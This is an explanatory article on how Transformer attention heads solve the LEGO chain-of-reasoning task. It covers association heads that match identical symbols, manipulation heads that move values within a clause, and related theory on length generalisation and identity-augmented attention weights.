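# Association and manipulation heads in Transformers trained on algorithmic tasks

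## What is an attention head, and on what task were these two kinds described?

An attention head is a component of the Transformer, the neural network architecture behind most current language models. A Transformer takes in a sequence of symbols, keeps one vector of numbers for each position, and updates those vectors layer by layer. Attention heads carry information from one position to another. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the architecture for machine translation and noted that individual heads in the trained models clearly performed different tasks.

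Two such specialised kinds are association heads, which link identical symbols however far apart they are, and manipulation heads, which link nearby positions whatever symbols they hold. Zhang, Backurs and colleagues introduced the terms in a Microsoft Research study, *Unveiling Transformers with LEGO* (2022). They wanted to know what a Transformer learns when it learns to follow a chain of reasoning, and they thought this would be very hard to find out from models trained on hundreds of billions of words of uncontrolled text. So they built a small artificial task, LEGO (Learning Equality and Group Operations), in which the correct answer and every step towards it are known in advance.

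### Inside a Transformer layer

Text enters a Transformer as tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary. In ordinary text a token is a word or part of a word, and in LEGO it is a single character such as `b` or `=`. An embedding table turns each token into a vector, which has 768 numbers in the models discussed here. The table gives every `b` the same vector, so the network adds a second vector, which depends only on position, to distinguish a `b` at the start of the input from one near the end.

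The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which adds its output to the vector at each position instead of overwriting it. At any depth, the vector is therefore the original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself, but a component in layer 2 can add information along some directions of the 768-dimensional space, and a component in layer 9 can read it if nothing in between has cancelled it.

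This picture is slightly too simple for the models in the LEGO study. Transformers also use layer normalisation, which re-centres and rescales a vector to keep training stable. Modern models normalise the input to each block, but early ones normalised its output (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). The older design rescales the running sum itself twice per layer.

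Each layer has two blocks, first a set of attention heads that work in parallel, then a feed-forward network. A head does the following for every position i:

```
score(i, j) = (x_i W_Q) · (x_j W_K) / √d
A(i, j)     = exp(score(i, j)) / Σ_k exp(score(i, k))
output(i)   = Σ_j A(i, j) · (x_j W_V W_O)
```

Here x_i is the residual-stream vector at position i, and the four W matrices are weights learned during training. W_Q, W_K and W_V each reduce a vector from 768 numbers to d, which is 64 in these models, and W_O expands the result back to 768. We call x_i W_Q the query of position i, x_j W_K the key of position j, and x_j W_V its value, which is different from the value of a LEGO variable. The score is large when the query and key point in the same direction.

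The second line of the formula is the softmax, which turns any list of scores into positive weights that sum to 1 and exaggerates differences. If a position scores 1 against one position and 0 against each of two others, the weights are about 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21. If the 1 becomes a 4, the weights are about 0.96, 0.02 and 0.02. Vaswani and colleagues divide by √d because dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and large scores push the softmax to an extreme where training barely changes the weights.

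The head's attention map is the table of the numbers A(i, j). It has one row for each position that receives information and one column for each position that supplies it, and every row sums to 1. "Position i attends to position j" means only that A(i, j) is large.

The four matrices work in two pairs. W_Q and W_K form the head's query-key part, which determines where the head attends. W_V and W_O form its output-value part, which determines what the head copies from there and in what form it arrives. Elhage and colleagues stress that the two parts are separable, and illustrate this with a thought experiment in which the network runs once to record all its attention maps, then again with the maps frozen at the recorded values. In a simplified Transformer with only attention layers, the output of the second run is a linear function of the input tokens, because the only nonlinear step was choosing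 where to attend.

An attention map therefore shows only what the query-key part computes. A head can put a weight of 0.9 on a position and still contribute almost nothing if its output-value part shrinks the vector there to nearly zero. Ferrando and colleagues make the same objection to explanations based on attention weights, which leave out the size of the vectors they multiply.

The outputs of all heads in a layer add up in the residual stream. Because the heads in a layer run in parallel, a head can only use the output of heads in earlier layers.

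The feed-forward network comes after the heads. It expands the vector at each position to a longer one (3,072 numbers here), applies a simple nonlinear function to each number, and shrinks the result back to 768 numbers. It uses the same weights at every position and never combines the vectors of two positions, so it can only transform information that is already at a position. If the value of one variable affects the answer for another variable elsewhere in the input, an attention head must have moved that information there.

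### The LEGO task

A LEGO input is a list of assignments, and the task is to give the value of every variable in it. Zhang and colleagues first define it in general terms, using a set of variables (lowercase letters), a set of possible values, and a group of operations, which can be chained together and undone. A clause such as `b=-a` sets the variable on the left to the result of applying an operation to the value on the right. One clause starts from a fixed root value, and every other clause uses a variable defined in another clause. The clauses must form a single chain, without branches or loops, so each variable has exactly one value.

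Most of the experiments use Task 1, the smallest interesting case. The values are 1 and −1, the operation `+` leaves a value as it is, `-` flips its sign, and the root value is 1. A sentence with n clauses is generated by drawing n letters, giving each the value 1 or −1 with equal probability, choosing the signs that fit those values, and shuffling the clauses. Guessing is right half the time, so accuracy near 50% on a variable means the network has learned nothing about it. With ten clauses or more, there are well over a billion valid sentences.

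Each clause has five tokens: the variable on the left, the equals sign, the operation, the symbol on the right and a semicolon. A sentence of n clauses also has a start marker and an end marker, so its length is 5n+2 tokens, or 62 for the usual n=12.

The network predicts each variable's value at the first token of the clause that defines it. A linear classifier maps the final vector at that position to one of the two values. Each variable appears on the left of exactly one clause, so it gets exactly one prediction. The network makes all the predictions in a single pass through its layers, so it cannot output an intermediate result and use it as input later.

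Task 2 replaces the two operations with the six symmetries of an equilateral triangle, which also serve as the values. They are the rotations by 120° and 240°, the three reflections, and the operation that leaves the triangle unchanged. The order of operations matters in this group, because rotating the triangle and then reflecting it gives a different result from doing the same two operations in reverse. The network also has to memorise 36 combinations of operation and value instead of 4. Task 2 was much harder, and some randomly initialised networks had trouble fitting even the training examples.

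Other researchers have since used the task, partly in changed form. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, use LEGO to study state tracking, which means following the state of something as a series of operations changes it. Their network writes out each intermediate value, unlike the 2022 networks. Redman, Johnson and Robinson (2026), in *Shortcut Solutions Learned by Transformers Impair Continual Compositional Reasoning*, keep the single pass and the original architectures but train on related versions of the task one after another. They shortened the chains to four variables in training and six in testing because the original lengths had proved difficult, especially with the triangle group. To examine the attention maps more closely, they also reduced the networks to six layers with one head per layer.

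### A worked example, and the two transfers it needs

The following input, which Zhang and colleagues use to explain how they number variables, serves as the running example throughout:

`b=-a; d=-c; c=+b; a=+1;`

A person solving this by hand starts with the only clause that contains a number, which gives a=1. Then `b=-a` gives b=−1, `c=+b` gives c=−1, and `d=-c` gives d=1. The table lists the clauses in input order. Token positions count from the start marker, which has position 0, and the chain numbers follow the 2022 study's convention of counting from #0 at the root.

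| Clause | Token positions | Number in the chain | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| `b=-a;` | 1–5 | #1 | b = −1 |
| `d=-c;` | 6–10 | #3 | d = 1 |
| `c=+b;` | 11–15 | #2 | c = −1 |
| `a=+1;` | 16–20 | #0 | a = 1 |

At every step of this calculation, a network has to move information between positions. The value of `a` becomes available at position 16, where `a` is defined, but `a` also appears in the clause for `b`, at position 4. The network has to move the value from one occurrence of the letter to the other, which Zhang and colleagues call association. It then has to move the value from the right side of the clause to the left, from position 4 to position 1, and flip its sign on the way, which they call manipulation. The same two moves repeat for `c` and again for `d`.

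The example takes seven transfers. Four stay within a clause and always span three positions in the same direction, because every clause has the same format. The other three run between clauses and span 12, 13 and 2 positions, some to the left and some to the right, depending on the shuffle. A head that makes transfers within a clause can use position and ignore the letters, while a head that makes transfers between clauses has to use the letters and ignore position. The paper defines the two kinds of head by this contrast.

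Distance alone is not enough to distinguish the two kinds of head, however. The two occurrences of `c` are at positions 9 and 11, closer together than the two ends of a single clause. If an attention map for this input shows position 9 attending to position 11, the head may be matching letters or only attending to nearby positions. Finding out which requires other inputs, with the clauses in a different order.

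The seven transfers also describe how a person would solve the problem. A trained network may get to the same answers by another route.

### BERT and ALBERT

The 2022 study uses two existing architectures. The first is BERT, a general-purpose language model that Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) built at Google. Its base version has 12 layers with 12 heads each, and every layer has its own weights, so there are 144 separate heads.

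BERT lets every position attend to positions on both sides of it. GPT models, which generate text from left to right, let each position attend only to itself and earlier positions. The difference is decisive for LEGO because an answer can depend on a later clause. In the running example, the answer for `b` comes from position 1 but depends on a clause that begins at position 16, and under the GPT restriction no information from that clause could reach position 1. Redman and colleagues kept to BERT and ALBERT partly for this kind of reason, since they would have had to change the task and the training to use left-to-right models.

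ALBERT, introduced by Lan, Chen and colleagues (2019) in *ALBERT*, is a version of BERT designed to use less memory. Its base version also has 12 layers, but they all share the same weights, so it has only 12 distinct sets of head weights, one for each head in the shared layer. This sharing and a smaller embedding table reduce the number of parameters from 108 million to 12 million. A head's attention map can still differ from layer to layer because each layer receives different input vectors.

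Zhang and colleagues were particularly interested in this repetition because it resembles a loop in a computer program, and the obvious way to solve LEGO is with a loop that resolves one more variable on each round. In their experiments, ALBERT gave correct answers somewhat further along the chain than BERT when both started from random weights.

### How the networks were trained

The standard experiment uses sentences of n=12 clauses, with 120,000 for training and 12,000 for testing. A check confirmed that the two sets did not overlap. Training ran for 200 epochs (complete passes through the training sentences) in batches of 1,000, for a total of 24,000 weight updates. The optimiser was Adam, a standard method for adjusting weights, with a learning rate of 0.00005 that declined during training.

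The experiments differ in their supervision, meaning the set of variables for which the network receives the correct answer during training. In one version, it receives answers for all 12 variables. In the other, it receives answers for only the first six in the chain, #0 to #5, and is then tested on all 12. Success on #6 and beyond is called length extrapolation.

Every training sentence has all twelve clauses, of which six are supervised. Because the clauses are shuffled, those six can appear anywhere in the sentence, so all position vectors get trained. If the model were trained on six-clause sentences and tested on twelve-clause ones, the position vectors for the second half of the input would be untrained, and that alone could make it fail on long sentences.

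Some networks start with random weights, and others with the published weights of BERT or ALBERT. Those models were pretrained on books and English Wikipedia, mainly to fill in hidden words, and their pretraining included nothing like LEGO. Comparing the two starting points led to the identification of the two kinds of head, because pretrained BERT did far better on the later variables and some of its attention maps showed both patterns before any training on the task.

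The exact accuracies are uncertain because they varied considerably from run to run, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to a training set that is small for networks of this size. The curves for the three runs of the standard experiment in their appendix differ visibly, but in all three ALBERT extrapolates better than BERT from random weights, and pretrained BERT better than randomly initialised BERT.

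## How does an association head find the same symbol elsewhere in the input?

An association head has to give a high score to pairs of positions that hold the same symbol and a low score to all other pairs. The attention formula suits this well because a dot product measures how similar two vectors are.

### Matching symbols with a dot product

Multiplying out the formula for the score brings the two query-key matrices together:

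```
score(i, j) = x_i M x_jᵀ / √d,   where M = W_Q W_Kᵀ
```

W_Q and W_K affect where the head attends only through their product M. Many different pairs give the same M, so inspecting either matrix alone is not very informative.

Suppose that x_i is the embedding of the token at position i, that every embedding has length 1, and that M is c times the identity matrix. The score is then c/√d times the dot product of the two embeddings. Two occurrences of `a` have the same embedding, so their dot product is 1 and their score is c/√d. The embeddings of `a` and `=` have a dot product near 0 if they point in unrelated directions. This is normal in 768 dimensions, where two random vectors of length 1 typically have a dot product of about ±0.04. Equal tokens therefore score high however far apart they are, while other pairs score near zero.

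A real head can only approximate the identity matrix, because W_Q and W_K reduce 768 numbers to 64, which limits M to a rank of at most 64. But M only has to act like the identity on the embeddings of the tokens in use. LEGO Task 1 has 33 symbols (26 letters, the two operations, `1`, `=`, the semicolon and the two markers), so 64 dimensions are enough to give each symbol a direction orthogonal to the others. BERT's full vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens is too large for that. If the tokens had random directions in 64 dimensions, two different tokens would typically have a dot product of about 0.12, so matching would still work but with more noise.

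The letter's embedding remains in the residual stream in deeper layers, so a head in layer 9 can compare letters along much the same directions as a head in layer 1. The layer 9 head's output-value part can copy the variable's value rather than the letter.

Finding the other occurrence of the symbol is useful only once that position has the value. In the first layer, the `b` at position 14 can already attend to the `b` at position 1, but position 1 does not have a value yet.

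### The target pattern in the running example

Zhang and colleagues wrote down the exact pattern they wanted from an association head when they trained random networks to mimic one:

```
A(i, j) = 1   if positions i and j hold the same token and i ≠ j
A(i, j) = 0   otherwise
```

They then divided every row by its sum. They set the diagonal to zero because an association head they had found in pretrained BERT had an almost empty diagonal.

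The running example, `b=-a; d=-c; c=+b; a=+1;`, has 22 tokens including the two markers. Four of its rows look like this:

| Row (position) | Token | Positions with non-zero weight | Weight on each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | `a` | 16 | 1 |
| 16 | `a` | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | `=` | 7, 12, 17 | 1/3 |
| 6 | `d` | none | undefined (0/0) |

The two rows for `a` mirror each other, but only row 4 helps solve the task, because the value starts at position 16. The row for `=` does not help in LEGO and appears only because identity matching treats variables and punctuation the same way. In a sentence of twelve clauses, every equals sign attends to the other eleven.

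`d` is the last variable in the chain, so no other clause uses it and it occurs only once. Its row therefore contains only zeros and cannot be divided by its sum. `1` and the start and end markers also occur only once, so every twelve-clause sentence has at least four all-zero rows out of 62. These rows are more common in the random sequences that the mimicking procedure uses for training. If such a sequence has 62 tokens drawn uniformly from the 33 symbols, about 15% of its positions hold a symbol that occurs nowhere else. The paper does not specify a target for these rows.

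The softmax makes a trained head's attention weights sum to 1, even when no position has a high score. In that case, the weights are nearly uniform and the head copies an average over the whole sentence. For `d`, this does little harm to the transfers that matter, because the value of `d` comes from within its own clause.

Elsewhere in the same paper, Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem in a modified BERT where some heads have fixed attention maps. Their association map for this model omits the condition that i and j must differ, so every token matches at least itself and every row has a positive sum. In the running example, `d` attends entirely to itself, each `=` gives 1/4 of its weight to each of the four equals signs, and each `a` divides its weight equally between itself and the other `a`. The drawback is that only half of a variable's weight goes to the occurrence the head is meant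 to find.

### Keeping a token from matching itself

The empty diagonal also needs an explanation, because every token is identical to itself. If M compared only token embeddings, a head could not treat the position pair (4, 4) differently from (4, 16), since positions 4 and 16 hold the same symbol.

The position vectors make a difference possible. In the first layer, x_i is the sum of a token embedding e_i and a position vector p_i (leaving aside normalisation), so the score has four parts:

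```
x_i M x_jᵀ = e_i M e_jᵀ + e_i M p_jᵀ + p_i M e_jᵀ + p_i M p_jᵀ
```

If M were a multiple of the identity in every direction, the position vectors would make the problem worse. A position vector matches only itself, so the pair (4, 4) would score for both the letter and the position, while (4, 16) would score only for the letter. Suppose each match adds 6.3 to the final score, the sentence has 62 tokens, and all other pairs score zero. Position 4 would then put 99.8% of its attention weight on itself and 0.2% on the other `a`.

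An association head with an empty diagonal therefore needs an M that acts like a positive multiple of the identity on token embeddings and a negative multiple on position vectors. If the two parts are equally large, they cancel on the diagonal, and a position attends to itself no more than to an unrelated token. A larger negative part makes the position attend to itself even less.

This works well only if different positions have clearly different vectors. If nearby positions have similar vectors, the penalty also applies partly to them. In the running example, that would weaken the match between the two occurrences of `c`, which are only two positions apart.

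The four-part score shows how a head could produce the empty diagonal. Zhang and colleagues displayed the attention maps but did not analyse the weights behind them, so we can't tell from their work whether BERT does it this way.

### How large the score lead has to be

Even if every unrelated position scores zero, it still receives some weight, because exp(0) is 1. Suppose a sentence has n tokens, one of them matches, and its score is s higher than all the others. The softmax then gives

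```
weight on the match = exp(s) / (exp(s) + n − 1)
```

In a standard LEGO sentence of 62 tokens, the matching token gets an attention weight of 0.9 if its score exceeds the score of each other token by s, where exp(s) = 9 × 61 = 549, so s is about 6.3. Each score is the dot product of query and key divided by √64 = 8, so the dot product must be about 50 higher for the match than for the other tokens.

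The same lead is worth less in a longer input:

| Tokens in the input | Weight on the match with a lead of 6.3 | Lead needed for a weight of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 22 (running example) | 0.96 | 5.2 |
| 62 (twelve clauses) | 0.90 | 6.3 |
| 512 (BERT's maximum) | 0.52 | 8.4 |

At 512 tokens, almost half of what the head copies comes from unrelated positions, an effect called dilution. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the length, by about 2.3 for every tenfold increase, so a head can compensate with moderately larger weights. But training on short inputs may stop increasing the weights once the model answers those inputs correctly.

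Symbols that occur often are less vulnerable because the weights on their matches add up. An equals sign in a twelve-clause sentence has eleven matches, which together receive 99% of the weight when the lead is 6.3. A variable has at most one other occurrence to add weight.

The standard LEGO experiment does not test for dilution, because its training and test sentences are all the same length. Researchers have to lengthen the input, as Huang and colleagues did, to find out whether a learned match still works.

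### How training can produce a matching head

The argument so far shows that weights for identity matching exist. Huang and colleagues prove that gradient descent finds such weights in a simplified network, and their proof explains why it does.

The model has no position vectors and a single layer, which consists of one attention step followed by a feed-forward network. Each position holds a whole clause instead of a single token. A clause has five slots. An assignment such as `b=-a` fills the first three with `b`, `-` and `a`, and an answer such as `a=1` fills the last two. Empty slots contain zeros. The input lists all the assignments, then the answers found so far. The model outputs the next answer, which becomes part of the input for the next step.

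In this form, the running example begins with the assignments `b=-a`, `c=+b` and `d=-c`, and the answer `a=1`. The network must find the assignment with `a` on its right side, take the operation and the new variable from it, and output `b=-1`. It then repeats the procedure with `b`.

All parts of a clause already share a position here, so no head has to move information within a clause. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this allows one layer to learn a lookup that would otherwise take at least two, as induction heads in language models do. The theorem therefore covers association but not manipulation.

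A single matrix Q takes the place of M. It consists of 25 blocks, one for each pair of slots, and only two of them are trainable:

- Block (4,3) compares the variable in the latest answer with the variable on the right side of each assignment. It can connect `a=1` to `b=-a`.
- Block (4,4) compares the variable in the latest answer with the variable in every answer, including the latest one itself.

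The embeddings are orthonormal (each has length 1 and is at right angles to the others), so each number in a block is the score for one pair of symbols. Identity matching means the numbers on the diagonal are large and the rest are small. All the numbers start at zero, so attention starts out uniform.

In this network, it is useful for a symbol to match itself. The current value is stored in the latest answer, so the head should split its weight about evenly between `a=1` and `b=-a`.

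Training has two stages. In the first, chains have only one step, so the input contains one assignment and one answer. The network needs both, so uniform attention is enough, and only the feed-forward network learns. It learns how each operation changes each value. In the second stage, chains have two steps and only Q learns.

The input now contains an irrelevant assignment. At the first step, the two assignments and the one answer each receive a third of the attention, so the feed-forward network gets both operations. The network then gives similar support to the correct value and the value the wrong operation would produce. Increasing the diagonal of block (4,3) shifts attention to the right assignment and reduces the error. Increasing block (4,4) would strengthen the wrong answer along with the right one, so block (4,4) grows more slowly at first.

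Once the head finds the right assignment, most of the remaining error comes from the second step. The input now contains two answers, and the network has to apply the operation to the newer one. This makes block (4,4) grow as well. By the end, both diagonals have reached about C log V, where V is the vocabulary size and C is a constant, and the difference between them approaches zero as V grows. All other numbers stay close to their starting values.

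The diagonal entries grow largest because each training chain uses randomly chosen variable names. Whenever `a` is the current variable, the correct assignment contains `a`, so the updates to the pair (a, a) accumulate. The pair (a, k) occurs only occasionally, and always in an irrelevant clause, so its updates stay much smaller.

The theorem applies when exactly one operation turns any given value into any other given value, a property known in group theory as simply transitive. Both tasks in the 2022 study have this property. In Task 1, for example, only `-` turns 1 into −1. For such operations, a network trained on chains of one and two steps also solves much longer ones:

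```
accuracy ≥ 1 − 1/poly(V)   for every chain length L ≤ O(V^c*),   with 0 < c* < 1
```

At a chain length of two, the share of attention outside the two correct clauses is at most of order 1/V^c*, which Huang and colleagues call attention concentration. The length guarantee follows from this by the same arithmetic as in the dilution table. The softmax exponentiates scores, so a score lead proportional to log V becomes a power of V. Each irrelevant clause adds only about 1 to the softmax denominator, so irrelevant clauses don't take a substantial share of attention until there are roughly V^c* of them.

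### Why permutations are harder

The guarantee is much weaker when the operations are all the permutations of a set of values. With five values there are 120 permutations, and for any two values, 24 of them turn the first into the second. An irrelevant assignment can therefore contain a different permutation that happens to produce the correct next value. Huang and colleagues call such assignments distractors. Attending to a distractor still produces the right answer, so the training error can approach zero before attention has fully concentrated on the right clause. This incompletely concentrated attention is more easily diluted in a longer input.

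For this case they prove that a network trained on chains of up to 2^k steps can solve chains of 2^(k+1) steps, twice the length. The head puts at least 99% of its weight on the two correct clauses, but that share is not guaranteed to approach 100% as the vocabulary grows. Experiments support the claim that training on short chains must fail beyond a constant multiple of the training length, but the theorem does not prove it.

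The experiments used one-layer networks with two heads, trained on five-step chains. One set of chains used C6, the six rotations of a hexagon, where exactly one rotation leads from any given position to any other. The other set used S5, the 120 permutations of five values. In testing, the networks continued from their own answers, and a chain counted as correct only if every answer was correct. To get 99% of 160-step chains right, a network can make an error on only about one step in 16,000.

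Accuracy was nearly perfect on C6 up to 160 steps, 32 times the training length, but it dropped much sooner on S5, consistent with the constant-factor prediction.

Huang and colleagues then trained the S5 network on its own output. The network trained on five-step chains generated labels for ten-step chains, a network trained on those labels generated labels for 20-step chains, and one more round reached 40 steps. After that, S5 accuracy matched C6 accuracy up to 160 steps. Since the same architecture could solve long chains, the earlier weakness came from training on short ones.

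Distractors can explain only part of this large difference in accuracy, because they occur at similar rates in the two tasks. If the operations in a chain are random, another assignment in an S5 chain is a distractor with probability 24/120, or one in five. In a C6 chain, it is a distractor if it contains the same rotation, with probability one in six. In the theory, the number of values may grow faster with the vocabulary for rotations than for permutations, which makes distractors rarer for rotations, but the experiment uses six values for rotations and five for permutations.

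Another difference in the proof may matter more. With rotations, the feed-forward network learns to respond about equally strongly to the operation and the current value, but with permutations it responds much more strongly to a correct operation than to a correct value. This makes it harder for training to keep attention balanced between the assignment and the latest answer, and the proof shows only that the imbalance stays below a small constant.

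The attention maps partly fit the theory. Averaged over 100 sentences, they showed most of the weight on the two correct clauses at the training length. When the test chains grew from 10 to 20 steps, both weights fell, as the dilution formula predicts. In S5, attention to the right assignment weakened at later steps, while in C6 it stayed fairly even. Attention to the latest answer was stable in S5 but dropped sharply in C6, with no visible loss of accuracy. Huang and colleagues conjecture that attention to the assignment is what matters for longer chains.

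Attention also followed the shared variable to its new place when the order of the assignments was shuffled. If the tested network, like the one in the theorem, had no position vectors, this result was guaranteed, because a single attention layer without them computes the same weighted sum whatever the order of the earlier clauses.

### What the theorem assumes

The proof describes what happens as the vocabulary grows without limit and does not give a value for c*, so it does not show whether a network with a few hundred variable names will reach 160 steps or 20. It also assumes that the number of operations stays very small compared with the vocabulary, and it caps the network's outputs to keep the analysis manageable.

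Some of its other assumptions build in part of what would otherwise have to be learned. The 23 blocks of Q that stay at zero include all the comparisons that might lead to a different solution, such as matching a variable with an operation. Training the feed-forward network before the head means that neither has to adapt to changes in the other. The training data also include the correct answer to every earlier step, whereas the networks in the 2022 study had to resolve the chain internally in one pass.

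A head in BERT has to learn to ignore position when it matches symbols, a difficulty that models without position vectors avoid. Huang and colleagues suggest that position vectors may be one reason why Transformers often fail on longer inputs. But BERT needs these vectors to tell which symbols belong to the same clause. Huang and colleagues also accept that models without position information often perform worse in practice, because such models cannot easily combine neighbouring tokens.

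The orthonormal embeddings make the network learn each symbol separately. The score for the pair (a, a) increases only if `a` appears in training, and that increase has no effect on the score for (k, k). A symbol that never appeared in training would keep a score of zero and match nothing. According to the paper, its results also hold for embeddings that are only roughly orthogonal, but the network would still have to learn those symbols more or less one by one.

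### Adding an identity term to the weights

*When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* (Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues, 2023) studies how transformers can match new symbols. Its tasks are built from templates such as `α=1; β=-1; print(α)`, where the answer is 1 whatever names replace the Greek letters. The test examples use only names that never occurred in training. In the simplest task, the network must decide whether two symbols are the same. For example, it might train on AA, BB and AB and then have to classify CC and CD.

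An ordinary feed-forward network without attention cannot learn this, however much data it gets. Boix-Adserà and colleagues say it fails because it compares inputs by the number of positions where they match. CC matches neither AA nor AB at any position, so the network has no basis for grouping it with AA rather than AB.

A Transformer also has access to information about which positions hold the same symbol. If X is the matrix with one row per position and a 1 in the column for the symbol there, then X Xᵀ has a 1 wherever two positions hold the same symbol. The association matrix of Zhang and colleagues is X Xᵀ with the diagonal removed. Renaming the symbols does not change X Xᵀ, so it is the same for AA and CC. Even a head with random weights provides some of this information, since two occurrences of a symbol get the same score apart from the effect of their positions.

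Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove that this is enough. In their analysis, the attention weights stay random, the network is infinitely wide, and only the final layer learns. The error on a new example is then, with high probability, at most

```
C √(log(1/δ) / n) + C √(1/ρ)
```

where n is the number of training examples, δ is the allowed probability of failure and C is a constant. The quantity ρ measures the diversity of the symbols: it is 1 divided by the probability of the symbol most likely to appear in an example. If a template has two variables and draws their names evenly from 26 letters, each letter appears in 2 out of 26 examples and ρ is 13. More examples with the same 26 letters reduce only the first term, so the network also needs more symbols.

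In practice, even simple templates took a surprisingly large amount of data. To reduce it, Boix-Adserà and colleagues add one trainable number to each head, which supplies identity matching directly:

```
W_K W_Qᵀ   becomes   W_K W_Qᵀ + a I
```

The extra identity term adds a multiple of x_i · x_j to every score, so it works even for symbols that did not appear in training. It also has full rank, which the product of two narrow matrices cannot have. On several template tasks, adding this single parameter reduced the training data needed by about a factor of ten. The term also makes every position match itself, so the ordinary weights still have to cancel these self-matches where a task requires it.

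The same change to the output-value part replaces W_V W_Oᵀ with W_V W_Oᵀ + b I, which lets the head copy a vector unchanged from the position it attends to. Without this term, Transformers with large embeddings fail even to copy symbols absent from training. This is because early training changes the weights only along the directions of the training symbols, and in a high-dimensional space a new symbol's direction is almost at right angles to all of them.

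An association head must find the other occurrence of a variable and then copy something from it. But in LEGO it copies a value from a small fixed set, so the difficulty with new symbols affects only the first step.

The two changes also helped slightly on ordinary text. Boix-Adserà and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model with 117 million parameters, from random weights on two collections of Wikipedia articles. The changes added 288 parameters, two for each of the model's 144 heads. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next token better, fell from 64.00 to 60.46 on the smaller collection and from 16.83 to 16.40 on the larger one. Because the experiment made both changes at once, it does not show how much of the gain came from matching or from copying.

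They also found that some heads in the pretrained GPT-2 already have unusually strong diagonals in their weights, much like the terms added by hand. They suggest that these diagonals may be why the pretrained model learned a template task better than a randomly initialised one. Zhang and colleagues gave a similar explanation for pretrained BERT's advantage on LEGO, but their evidence came from attention maps instead of weights. The link between GPT-2's diagonals and its better learning is still only a correlation, because pretraining changes much else in the network.

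## How does a manipulation head move a value within a clause?

Because the two variables in a LEGO clause are always three positions apart, a manipulation head only needs attention scores that depend on distance.

### Scores that depend on the offset

In the four-part score for BERT's first layer, the term p_i M p_jᵀ compares two position vectors and ignores the tokens. If this term outweighs the others and depends only on the offset j − i, the head treats every clause alike:

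```
A(i, j)   = w(j − i)
output(i) = Σ_k w(k) · (x_{i+k} W_V W_O)
```

A manipulation head gives each position a weighted sum of its neighbours, with the same weights everywhere except at the ends of the input. Pairs of positions with the same offset lie on a diagonal of the attention map, so these weights appear as a band along the main diagonal. This operation is a convolution, and Zhang and colleagues also tried replacing such heads with actual convolutions.

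BERT learns a separate vector for each position, so positions 1 and 4 are only guaranteed to get the same score as positions 31 and 34 if training arranges the vectors suitably. For example, the vectors could lie on a circle, with position i at angle iθ. If M rotates a vector by 3θ, the score is proportional to cos((j − i − 3)θ), which peaks when j = i + 3, wherever the clause appears.

### The target band and the distance it leaves

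For their mimicking experiments, Zhang and colleagues wrote down a target for the manipulation head as well. Each row of the map contains a small bell-shaped kernel, which they divide by its sum:

```
[1, 2, 4, 2, 1]   →   [0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1]
```

The largest entry lies on the diagonal, so each position gives the most weight to itself, whereas the association target has an empty diagonal. A weight halves when its score drops by ln 2, or about 0.69. In a sentence of 62 tokens, the score at the centre must exceed the scores outside the band by about 7.7 to keep 99% of the weight inside the band.

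For the clause `b=-a;` in the running example, the target gives these weights:

| Row (position) | start marker | `b` | `=` | `-` | `a` | `;` | `d` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `b` (1) | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| `=` (2) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| `-` (3) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| `a` (4) | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The first row has slightly larger weights because the kernel extends past the start of the input and the remaining weights must still sum to 1.

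The row for `b` has a zero in the column for `a` because the kernel reaches only two positions and the two variables are three positions apart. A head that matches the target exactly therefore cannot move the value between them in one step. This follows from the paper's definitions, but the paper does not report it.

Two such heads in successive layers can move the value. It can pass through the equals sign, with a combined weight of 0.22 × 0.1, or through the minus sign, with a combined weight of 0.11 × 0.2. The two paths have a total weight of about 0.044, or exactly 0.04 in a clause away from the start of the sentence.

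The output-value part can amplify the vector, so a small weight is not a problem in itself. Interference from the neighbouring clause is more serious. The variable `d` at position 6 should receive the value of `c` from position 9, but `a`, the last variable of the previous clause, is closer, at position 4. After two steps, `d` receives `c` with a weight of 0.04 and `a` with a weight of 0.12. If the network just copied values through the band twice, the wrong value would arrive three times as strongly as the right one.

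Moving the value to the operation symbol first could keep the head from copying the wrong value. This symbol is the middle token of its clause, and the kernel is exactly as wide as a clause, so the row for `-` covers just that clause and can receive only the correct value from the right. If the network then writes the result along a different direction of the residual stream, the next head can copy from that direction alone and ignore the unprocessed value of `a`. The definitions permit this route, but nobody has shown that a trained BERT uses it.

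A wider band, or one centred three positions to the right, would reach the value directly. Zhang and colleagues report in a footnote that final performance was robust to the choice of pattern, as long as the pattern was local and the same at every position. The mimicking procedure also fixed only two heads in each layer and left the others free. The benefit of mimicking therefore does not depend on this particular kernel or show which route the values take.

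### Moving a value and changing its sign

To resolve `b=-a`, the network also has to reverse the sign of the value. The operation o and the value v are each +1 or −1, and the result is their product, but a head with fixed weights can only add vectors.

No weighted sum of o and v, even with a constant added, can equal their product. The results of any such sum for (1, 1) and (−1, −1) add up to the same total as its results for (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The products add up to 2 for the first two inputs and −2 for the other two.

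Addition still does part of the work, because one nonlinear step turns the sum into the product:

```
 o     v     s = o + v     |s| − 1
+1    +1         2            1
+1    −1         0           −1
−1    +1         0           −1
−1    −1        −2            1
```

The absolute value of s equals ReLU(s) + ReLU(−s), where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Two of the 3,072 units in a feed-forward layer are enough to compute it. BERT uses a smoothed version of ReLU, which gives about 1.91 instead of 2 for s = ±2, and the next set of weights can correct the difference.

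The two terms do not need equal weights. At the minus sign in the running example, the operation is already in the residual stream with a weight of 1, while the value of `a` arrives with a weight of 0.2. The absolute value of their sum is 1.2 if their signs match and 0.8 if they differ, and a linear map can turn these numbers into 1 and −1.

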